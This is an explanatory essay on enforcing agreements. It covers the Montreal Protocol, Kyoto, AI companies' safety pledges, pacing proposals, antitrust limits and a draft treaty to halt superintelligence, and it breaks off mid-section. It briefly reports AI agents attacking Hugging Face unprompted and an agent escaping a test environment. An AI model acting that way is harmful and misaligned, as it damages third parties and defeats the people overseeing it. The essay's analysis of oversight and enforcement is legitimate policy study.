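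North Korea's agreement with the fund was unusually strict. In March 2002 the committee that runs the fund approved compensation for ending the country's production of two CFCs used as refrigerants (CFC-11 and CFC-12), a CFC solvent (CFC-113), carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. According to a report to the parties published by the Ozone Secretariat, the fund would release the money in stages, after verifying that North Korea had permanently closed and dismantled the plants. If North Korea kept the plants, it would lose the remaining payments. Once they were dismantled, it would have to rebuild them to resume production, so the agreement also made later violations more expensive. Payment may have been more useful here than trade restrictions, which are less of a threat to a country with little foreign trade.

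| Provision | Effect on joining | Effect on keeping the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Trade restrictions | Outsiders lose access to members' markets | Members can't escape their obligations by leaving |
| Ten-year delay | Developing countries give up less at first | They have more time to meet the limits |
| Multilateral Fund | Only parties can receive money | Later instalments depend on earlier results |
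| Non-compliance procedure | No direct effect | Members that fall short get help and may lose privileges |

### What happens when a party falls short

The 1987 text left the parties to decide at later meetings how to handle violations. In 1992 they adopted a procedure and set up an Implementation Committee, which examines possible violations and recommends how to bring a party back into compliance. The procedure offers help first, and the parties can later suspend some of a violator's privileges under the treaty. This order makes sense where a government wants to comply but lacks the money or expertise. It would do less to deter a government that broke the rules deliberately and expected help if caught.

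Penalties are also harder to impose when everyone has to agree to them. The treaty allows votes, but the parties had never held one by July 2026, when a dispute over a seat on the Implementation Committee raised the possibility of the first, according to the Ozone Secretariat. In the Utrecht experiment by Van Miltenburg and colleagues, a unanimity rule blocked most of the penalties that members proposed. Governments can negotiate in ways those students couldn't, but a habit of consensus still favours assistance over punishment.

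Before the parties can respond to a violation, they have to detect it and work out who is responsible, which can be difficult. For example, scientists can calculate global emissions of HFC-23 from measurements of the atmosphere. In November 2026 the parties were still discussing a gap between those calculations and the emissions that countries report. The gap doesn't prove that any particular country has broken the treaty, because a global total doesn't show where the gas came from.

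More monitoring stations would help locate the sources. The parties discussed building them in poorly covered regions, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on arrangements for host countries. They also failed to agree on measures to improve reporting and combat illegal trade. They encouraged countries to share data on HFC-23 voluntarily and asked their scientific panel for more analysis of the gas.

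The fund gives the parties another way to press for information. It finances China's plan to phase out HCFC production, and in May 2025 its committee requested a summary of recent scientific studies on HFC-23 as part of that plan. A country that expects further payments has a reason to answer such requests, even if nobody can prove a violation.

### The penalty that Kyoto countries could avoid

The Kyoto Protocol's main penalty for exceeding an emissions limit was a lower limit in the next period. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to make up the 100 tonnes and cut a further 30. Barrett argues that this could not deter anyone, because the violator had to impose the penalty on itself.

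Suppose a country has a limit of 500 tonnes and emits 600. The rule takes 130 tonnes off its next limit, but the countries still had to negotiate that limit. If the country would otherwise have accepted 500 tonnes again, it could demand 630 and end up with 500 after the penalty. It could also accept the lower limit and exceed it again, which would only postpone the penalty further, or refuse to join the next agreement.

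Even this penalty was not legally binding. Kyoto required an amendment to make it binding, and then only on countries that ratified the amendment. Other parties could suspend a violator's right to trade emission permits, but that would hurt some of them too, because excluding a large seller would raise the price for buyers and excluding a large buyer would lower it for sellers.

The Montreal Protocol avoids the first problem because its cuts are permanent. A party that misses a limit can't demand a looser one as a condition of staying in the treaty, unless it is willing to face the trade restrictions.

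Kyoto's parties also had to weaken its terms to keep countries in. After the United States withdrew its support, the other parties gave Canada, Japan and Russia more generous allowances for carbon absorbed by forests and land. Countries could also comply by buying permits from states whose emissions had already collapsed. To help meet its target, Japan bought some from Ukraine, where emissions in 2006 were less than half their 1990 level. These purchases did not reduce the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, became much stricter as its membership grew.

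### Would countries have acted anyway?

The Montreal Protocol may have succeeded because it dealt with an easier problem. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, drawing on work by Cass Sunstein, points out that reasonable substitutes for CFCs were available and that most countries expected the benefits to exceed the costs. Some influential states stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. They did not face the kind of dilemma in the five-party game, so they needed no reward or penalty.

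Barrett accepts much of this. Ozone loss harms every country, mainly by causing skin cancer, and replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. He calls these conditions "unusually favourable", but adds that the problem looks easy only in hindsight.

The favourable conditions explain why rich countries acted, but they explain less well why other countries did. The British government's list of signatures and ratifications, published in March 1990, includes neither China nor India. India was then planning to expand its production and use of CFCs, and at first resisted joining. If such countries had stayed outside and taken over the market, they could have undone much of what the early members achieved. Even a state willing to act alone therefore had a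 reason to want the trade restrictions.

It is harder to tell whether the restrictions or the payments did more to bring these countries in. The import ban came due in January 1990 and the parties created the fund that June, so the dates don't show which mattered more. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) attributes the treaty's success to equity, flexibility and accountability, which gives more credit to the fund and the delayed schedules than Barrett's account does. The two accounts are compatible if countries wanted to avoid the restrictions but needed the payments to afford joining.

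The incentives still mattered, but they could be modest because substitutes were cheap. The fund has approved only about $125 million a year on average, and the trade restrictions covered a small group of products. If giving up CFCs had been as expensive as giving up fossil fuels, donors would have needed to pay far more, and a ban on trade in refrigerators and solvents would probably not have persuaded many governments.

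HFCs offer a partial test of the rival explanation. They warm the climate but don't deplete ozone, so a country that cuts them shares nearly all the benefit with the rest of the world. The parties added HFCs to the treaty in 2016 through the Kigali Amendment, which uses the same fund and provides for the same trade restrictions. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), almost all parties have met their first targets, and worldwide production and consumption peaked in 2023. This suggests that the treaty's design can work without large domestic benefits, although the early targets are modest and cheap substitutes are often available for HFCs too.

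## What AI companies gain or lose by keeping their safety commitments

Most of AI companies' safety promises have had no rewards or penalties comparable to the Montreal Protocol's fund and trade restrictions. Companies could hope for some goodwill if they kept their promises and risked some criticism if they didn't. The main exception is the European Union's code of practice, which offers simpler supervision to companies that sign it and is backed by a law that provides for fines. In 2026 several leading developers proposed slowing down together, but they haven't settled who would check compliance or what a violator would lose, and American antitrust law restricts what they could do to one another.

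### Pledges with little attached

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test models for dangers before release, share information about risks, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to let outsiders report vulnerabilities, label AI-generated content, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to major social problems.

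*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric for the eight commitments to score all 16 companies that signed them, based on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 54 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed a year after the first group. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of them scored zero.

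A company that scored zero may still have protected its model weights. Companies have commercial reasons to do so, and security reasons to say little about how. OpenAI's high score may partly reflect how much it publishes. For example, OpenAI (2025) reported on its own commitments before the Paris AI summit, mentioning its safeguards against insider threats and its public description of how it secures its research supercomputers. But nobody can reward or penalise a precaution they can't see, and Wang and colleagues point out that the White House commitments came with no mechanism for monitoring them.

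Several people interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called AI companies' safety pledges a good first step, because they are quicker and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed them at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with companies from Europe, the Middle East and Asia, such as Mistral AI, G42, Samsung and Zhipu.ai. Digital Watch's *Leading tech companies commit to responsible development of AI* (2024) also names Meta. The British government's page on the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024) had added more organisations by February 2025.

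Each company promised to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its models. According to Total Telecom, they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't mitigate its risks. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but the second promise, which matters much more, is much harder to check because the company largely decides which risks are too great and whether it has dealt with them.

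At the earlier Bletchley Park summit, in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that by late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. Those three lost only some good press as a result.

### The European code of practice

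The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever those companies are based. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice to help them comply. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all of these companies, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few that provide the most advanced models.

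Signing is voluntary, and the law firm Paul Weiss notes that the code creates no legally binding obligations of its own. A company that signs gains an accepted way to show that it is obeying the Act. The Commission says this brings less administrative work and more legal certainty than proving compliance by other means. It adds in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code. Signatories also meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

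The penalties come from the Act, which as adopted allows the Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When it sets a fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the company made in a code of practice. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the company withdraw it. The rules began to apply in August 2025, but SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that the AI Office could enforce them only from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026, so there has been little time to see how well this works.

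Companies that refuse to sign the code can also be fined, since they still have to obey the Act. A company can escape this risk only by keeping its models out of the EU, so the EU is using access to its market much as the Montreal Protocol's members used access to theirs. For companies to choose to sign, signing only has to be more convenient than the alternatives.

Most of the large developers signed the code. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the first 26 signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. It had earlier signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments, neither of which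 gave a regulator anything to enforce. One company's choices are weak evidence, but they illustrate that wide participation is easiest to get when a pledge requires little.

Lighter supervision is an awkward reward, because supervision is also how the Commission would catch a violator. Suppose a company has a 40 per cent chance of getting caught if it skips a required safety test, and signing the code lowers that to 20 per cent. The fine would have to be twice as large to deter it. A company might even sign because it plans to cheat, like the false signers in Han's model of commitments. The Commission can avoid this by reducing signatories' paperwork without inspecting them less. Its promise to concentrate on adherence to the code is compatible with that approach, but much depends on how closely it checks adherence.

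The maximum fine may also be too small to deter the most tempting violations. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion. If its chance of paying the maximum were 20 per cent, its expected loss would be €300 million, or 0.6 per cent of turnover. That is probably enough to make it file its documents on time, but it may not be enough to make it delay a model for several months if it believes the first company to reach some level of capability will dominate the market. Withdrawal from the EU market would hurt the company far more, although it could still use the model internally or sell it elsewhere.

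### Restraint that depends on rivals

No comparable law makes a company wait for its competitors, and companies now say more openly that they do not want to wait alone. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework saying that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026 because of the same concern about careless rivals.

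Such provisions could work as penalties, although critics see them as excuses. In the five-party game, a party that breaks the agreement while the others keep it gets 1.6 that round, compared with 1 for complying. If the others respond by giving up their own precautions, everyone gets 0 from then on. Breaking the agreement then yields less than complying if the chance of each further round is above 37.5 per cent, the point at which complying is worth 1/(1 − 0.375) = 1.6 in total. A developer that expects its rivals to retaliate like this has a reason to keep the agreement.

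The calculation may be different for an AI company. If a breach could give it a decisive lead, rivals might have no later chance to respond. OpenAI's clause was also too vague to be much of a threat, because it said only that OpenAI "may" change its requirements and let OpenAI decide whether a rival's safeguards were comparable. If the threat failed to deter a rival and OpenAI carried it out, two companies would be working without the safeguards instead of one, which is bad for everyone outside the race.

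More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies made the same complaint about competition in July 2026. In a signed statement, they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research.

### The pacing proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September that companies had to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. Amodei gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. The essay proposed three steps:

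1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee, as bank supervisors sometimes do.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step whether or not anyone else did. Later that month, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord creates no legally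 binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories left open the possibility of later legislation.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of this waiting period as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei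 Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits were meant to keep people in charge while AI continues to improve. They could rise as safety methods got better, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

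| Pledge or proposal | Reward for keeping it | Penalty for breaking it | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Goodwill from the government | None in law | The companies' boards and auditors |
| Anthropic's own delay and waiting period | A better reputation with recruits and customers | Damage to that reputation | Embedded evaluators |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Rivals hold back too | None named | Nobody named |
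| Amodei's proposed law | Rivals face the same rules | The government can block the model | Evaluators, licensed testers and public agencies |

### Whether reputation is enough

Amodei's case for acting first rests on rewards from outside the industry. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Those companies then tend to take more interest in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

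If this works as described, it avoids the second-order free rider problem, because an engineer who prefers a careful employer isn't making a sacrifice to enforce anything. But recruits can reward only what they know and care about. They can see a company's published safety policy but not whether it quietly skipped a safety test.

Mowshowitz (2026) raises two further objections in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give its competitors a false idea of what attracts talent. More seriously, Amodei concedes that leading the field gives a company more influence over others but also speeds everyone up. Someone who thinks Anthropic's precautions are far from adequate will see little benefit in having others match both its precautions and its pace.

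The delays may also achieve less than they appear to. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model to estimate their effects. The six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research would continue, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Keeping Anthropic's 14-day waiting period throughout the period of fastest progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would postpone it by about two months. All these estimates are very uncertain.

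Lifland's figures also measure only time. Anthropic said it would use the six weeks mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of the next model. That work could be worth more than two or three days. Still, the figures suggest that the delay may have been easier to accept than it sounds. OpenAI says it also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment. Both cases show that companies will sometimes stop on their own for a few weeks, but not that they would stop for a year while a rival carried on.

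Lifland would prefer to halt AI research as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks a halt is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because the technology has great benefits. Lifland nonetheless shares Amodei's support for the mandatory assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. He would also let the government block models, even though he expects bitter disputes over what counts as too dangerous, because the alternative is to trust the companies' own judgement.

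A law that made every company wait 60 days would also prevent any of them from gaining on the others, and each would lose mainly time. If only Anthropic waits, its rivals catch up by as much as 14 days with each new model.

Amodei also wants to keep existing liability law, which makes a company pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care, and argues that complying with new rules shouldn't protect it from such claims. Unlike the penalties for broken pledges in the AI race model, liability takes account of harm to outsiders. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is needed and that it isn't enough on its own.

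### Measuring a limit and checking it

A capability limit needs a measure that rivals can trust. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's loss, so a lower loss means better predictions. Under Pachocki's proposal, a company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

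Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss figures and offering to collaborate. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) argued that a limit on loss has serious drawbacks. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. It is also easy to game, and limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. For example, a company could stop pretraining just above the limit and add the missing capabilities in the later stage, producing a model that technically complies but is as dangerous as the one it had agreed not to build.

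A promise about how a company uses its models is even harder to verify from outside. An engineer could break a waiting period by asking the new model for help with next year's training code, and no customer would notice. The embedded evaluators are therefore especially important. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they monitor how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

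METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows both the benefits and limits of such access. METR, an independent evaluator, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It reports that it could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster.

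That is a sensible reason, but it makes enforcement harder. If OpenAI had agreed to hold back only while Anthropic did, it would have to rely on METR's judgement without seeing most of the evidence behind it. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. An evaluator could perhaps settle a narrow question, such as whether training had started before an agreed date. But two honest evaluators might disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate, and a company that wanted an excuse to resume could choose the evaluator it preferred.

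### When restraint looks like a cartel

Even if companies could agree on a measure and a checker, American law might forbid the agreement. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In September 2026 four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that much of the case concerns 12 September, when Amodei published the first essay and leaders of the three other companies publicly agreed with it. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

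The plaintiffs object only to companies deciding together to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself. Their position leaves it legal for a company to slow down alone, but competition makes that kind of restraint the hardest to sustain. The distinction helps explain why Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, has each company adopt the common limits individually. It is uncertain whether that is enough to avoid an antitrust claim, since the plaintiffs treat a set of public statements as evidence of an agreement.

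Penalties between companies would be legally riskier than a shared promise. If several developers agreed to stop sharing research with a rival that exceeded the limit, and to avoid any cloud provider that served it, that would be a group boycott, which courts have long viewed with suspicion. In the 1930s, an association of American dress designers refused to supply shops that sold copies of its members' designs. The Supreme Court ruled in 1941 that the boycott was illegal even if the copying was wrongful. Safety isn't a reliable defence either. In 1978 the Court rejected engineers' argument that competition on price would lead to dangerous buildings.

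Many of the mechanisms that work in theoretical models and laboratory experiments therefore need the state's permission when the parties are competing firms. A refundable deposit that a company loses by training too large a model would be an agreement to restrict output, and so would a fine that members impose on each other. A company takes less legal risk by acting alone, either criticising a rival or dropping its own precautions in response, but dropping precautions makes everyone less safe.

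Amodei had expected this problem. The September essay said it would help if the government mediated discussions between companies "or at least" enabled them. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei thought coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The complaint now includes both statements. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The administration's phrase implies that the companies want to protect themselves from competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) likewise calls the request a ruse, but suggests how companies could hold safety talks in the meantime.

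The critics have a point about a broad exemption. The companies already at the frontier would set the limits, and an agreement to slow down could let them spend less on research while charging the same prices. They might also set the limit just above what they had already built, which would stop a challenger from getting far ahead of them. But a government could permit agreements about specific safety limits, and penalties for exceeding them, without letting the companies discuss prices, customers or release dates for ordinary products. It could also impose the limits itself, as Amodei's proposed law would, so that the companies would not need an agreement.

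## Proposed agreements between states to halt or pause advanced AI

States don't have the antitrust problem that companies face, and they can impose much harsher penalties, including military force. The most detailed proposal for an agreement between states would allow these penalties against both members and outsiders, and would reserve advanced AI chips for members. But two simple models suggest that harsh penalties aren't enough, because the parties also have to avoid penalising honest members by mistake and discover violations in time to respond.

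### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research organisation that expects superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. In November 2025 its governance team published a draft treaty to prevent this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition, which other states would then join, to halt development towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

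The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly less than it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. A run of more than 10²² operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a monitored facility. Smaller groups are exempt from this requirement because 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the banned level.

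The proposed agreement also bans research that would make AI training more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, the 16 chips could do in three days what used to take them two years, and inspectors would have to look for dangerous training on ordinary computers.

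The limits apply mainly to training because Scher and colleagues didn't think the models of August 2025 could do much to advance AI research themselves. They warn that once models can, an agreement would also have to control how people use existing models, which would be far more intrusive. Models may already have reached that point, if Amodei is right that AI is speeding up its own development.

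### What members gain and what others face

The main reward for joining is access to chips. Only members would be allowed to own or operate AI chips that could be dangerous without supervision. The treaty's technical body would normally approve sales between members and refuse sales to outsiders. Replying to critics who worry about states that don't join, MIRI adds two more rewards: use of the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and financial help for poorer members. It also proposes a ban on importing AI services from non-members, whose companies could otherwise undercut those that pay for safety and monitoring.

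Like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, these measures depend on members controlling something outsiders need. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and the Taiwanese company TSMC produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. The chips outsiders already have would wear out or become obsolete within a few years, and outsiders couldn't easily replace them. The draft still lets outsiders rent monitored chips in members' data centres over the internet. This reduces the reward for joining, but Scher and colleagues note that members could end the rentals if necessary.

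| Measure | Effect on joining | Effect on keeping the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Access to chips | Members can buy them, outsiders normally can't | A violator may have to give them up |
| Inspections and on-site monitoring | Members have to accept them | Violations are easier to discover |
| Protection and asylum for whistleblowers | Little direct effect | Insiders have less to fear from reporting a violation |
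| Sanctions, trade restrictions and visa bans | Members can use them to press outsiders to join | Violators may face them |
| Sabotage and military force | Staying out gives no protection | Members may face them too |
| Withdrawal only after giving up large chip clusters | States may hesitate to sign | Members can't leave and keep the chips |

Article XII contains the harshest penalties. If there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to, a member may sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by force. Except in emergencies, it must first try milder measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also say publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

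The draft treats any unauthorised development above its training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A state outside the agreement that trained a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 could therefore, in principle, become a target, even if it was not close to building superintelligence.

A party could avoid the fine in the five-party pact by not signing, but Article XII penalises dangerous development wherever it happens. A state that wants to build superintelligence therefore can't avoid the penalties by staying out of the agreement.

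### The two members that can't be outvoted

The coalition's Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, decides by consensus, so either country can block a surprise inspection on its own territory or a ruling that it has broken the agreement. In the Utrecht experiment, the unanimity rule blocked most proposed penalties even though the accused had no vote.

Scher and colleagues partly make up for this. Each of the two countries would use its intelligence agencies to run its own verification, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. Either could also act under Article XII without the council's approval, although the council would review the action afterwards. So although the treaty creates a central institution, its two most important members would rely on peer penalties to enforce it against each other. Bombing the other's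 data centres would risk war between nuclear powers, so it is a less credible threat than resuming AI development.

An earlier version had stronger central enforcement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, let a council of 15 countries approve inspections by majority vote, so no single council member could block one. All member states also paid towards the budget, whereas in the November draft only council members do. The changes probably make joining easier for everyone, because the great powers can't be outvoted and small states don't have to finance the institution, though small states also lose their say in running it.

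Scher and colleagues mention some stronger arrangements that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips. Or they could place important AI facilities in third countries, much like a refundable deposit, and the host countries could confiscate or destroy them if their owner withdrew.

### Escalation, unequal gains and dangerous rewards

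The most obvious objection is that the treaty could start a war, because a member might misread the evidence or use the threat of superintelligence as a pretext. Scher and colleagues reply that a state which understood the danger would act whatever the treaty said, so it is better to agree on limits in advance. They also argue that a clear threat deters better than a vague one. As evidence that states already act against programs they consider dangerous, they cite the sabotage of Iran's uranium centrifuges, reported in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025.

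Those precedents show that states are willing to attack, but not that an attack would end the programme or avoid a wider conflict. The promise not to retaliate also binds only members, so a non-member whose data centre was bombed could still retaliate. Sanctions may not be enough either. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept developing weapons despite sanctions.

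Another objection is that the parties would gain unequally. The United States would give up its technological lead, while China might object to a rule that kept it in second place. Intelligence agencies and armed forces could get less intrusive inspections for sensitive sites, which might look unfair to everyone else. The drafters essentially answer that a superintelligence nobody controls would be equally fatal to all the parties. This gives a government a good reason to join only if it already believes the claim.

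Rewarding states with the technology the treaty is meant to control is also odd, because a state could join, build up its chip industry and then leave, much like the false signers in Han's model. The draft therefore restricts the machines that make chips more tightly than the chips themselves, since a factory could supply a violator for many years. Any transfer of these machines, even between members, needs the council's consent. The council can also cap annual chip production.

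A stricter treaty would require states to destroy existing chips and close the factories that make them. A violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give other states far longer to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips running under supervision because existing AI is useful. Keeping them makes membership more attractive but shortens the time between a decision to cheat and a dangerous result.

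They also accept that a system for tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, but argue that superintelligence in the hands of one company or state would concentrate power far more. How persuasive this is again depends on how likely one thinks superintelligence is without a treaty.

### How large a fine can be

Harsh penalties have another drawback: an honest member may suffer one by mistake. A simple model of AI developers, posted online in August 2026, shows how this risk limits the size of a fine. The reasoning also applies to states. The model's author reports having no formal training in game theory, but the algebra is short and easy to check.

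A party that stays out gets 0. A member gets a benefit V and spends C on following the rules. If it cheats secretly, it gains an extra G and spends H on hiding the violation. The inspectors impose a fine F on a cheat with probability p and, by mistake, on an honest member with probability q. The payoffs are:

- for an honest member, V − C − qF
- for a secret cheat, V + G − H − pF

The fine F must be more than (G + C − H)/(p − q), so that honesty is better for a party than cheating, and less than (V − C)/q, so that honesty is better than staying out of the agreement.

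In the model's example, V is 0.48, C is 0.2, G is 0.35 and H is 0.1. The inspectors fine half of all cheats and 6 per cent of honest members. The fine must be more than 0.45/0.44, or about 1.02, to deter cheating, but less than 0.28/0.06, or about 4.67, to keep honest members from staying out.

If the inspectors mistakenly fined 20 per cent of honest members, the fine would have to be above 1.5 to deter cheating and below 1.4 to make joining worthwhile, so no fine would do both.

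The model has no rewards, but suppose every member that is not fined gets a reward of 0.5. A member caught cheating then loses the reward as well as paying the fine, so the minimum fine falls by 0.5, to about 0.52. An honest member has a 94 per cent chance of getting the reward, so its expected reward is 0.47. This offsets much of the risk of a mistaken fine and raises the maximum fine to (0.28 + 0.47)/0.06, or 12.5.

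| | Smallest fine that deters cheating | Largest fine that honest members accept |
|---|---|---|
| Fine only, 6% of honest members fined | 1.02 | 4.67 |
| Fine and reward, 6% fined | 0.52 | 12.5 |
| Fine only, 20% fined | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Fine and reward, 20% fined | 1.0 | 3.4 |

Combining a reward with a fine works here even when inspectors fine a fifth of honest members, whereas a fine alone can't. Part of the benefit remains if the members pay for the reward themselves. With a 6 per cent error rate and an equal fee of 0.47 each, the maximum falls back to 4.67. But the minimum stays at 0.52, because honest members and cheats pay the same fee and only the cheats often fail to get the reward.

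The draft treaty changes the calculation differently because its penalties also apply to outsiders. If an innocent outsider faced the same 6 per cent risk of a mistaken penalty as an honest member, that risk would no longer be a reason not to join, and the upper limit would disappear. Joining might reduce the risk, since a member can invite inspectors to confirm that its data centres are harmless. But an innocent state might then join mainly to avoid being attacked by mistake, so its membership would be little evidence that the agreement is fair to it.

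In the model, the benefit of membership, V, also grows with the share of the world's frontier AI capacity that the agreement covers. V is 0.8 times that share, which the example assumes is 60 per cent. With a fine of 1.46, joining is worthwhile only if coverage exceeds 36 per cent. This supports starting with the United States and China, because joining a coalition of small states would bring little benefit.

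### Time to respond

A penalty also has to come soon enough. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a 36-month pause between two rival countries, one of which starts six months behind the other. Both agree to stop improving their AI while continuing safety research, but either could secretly keep improving it. The only penalty in the model is that the other country can resume development too if monitoring reveals the violation in time.

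The example gives each country these payoffs, before the cost of monitoring:

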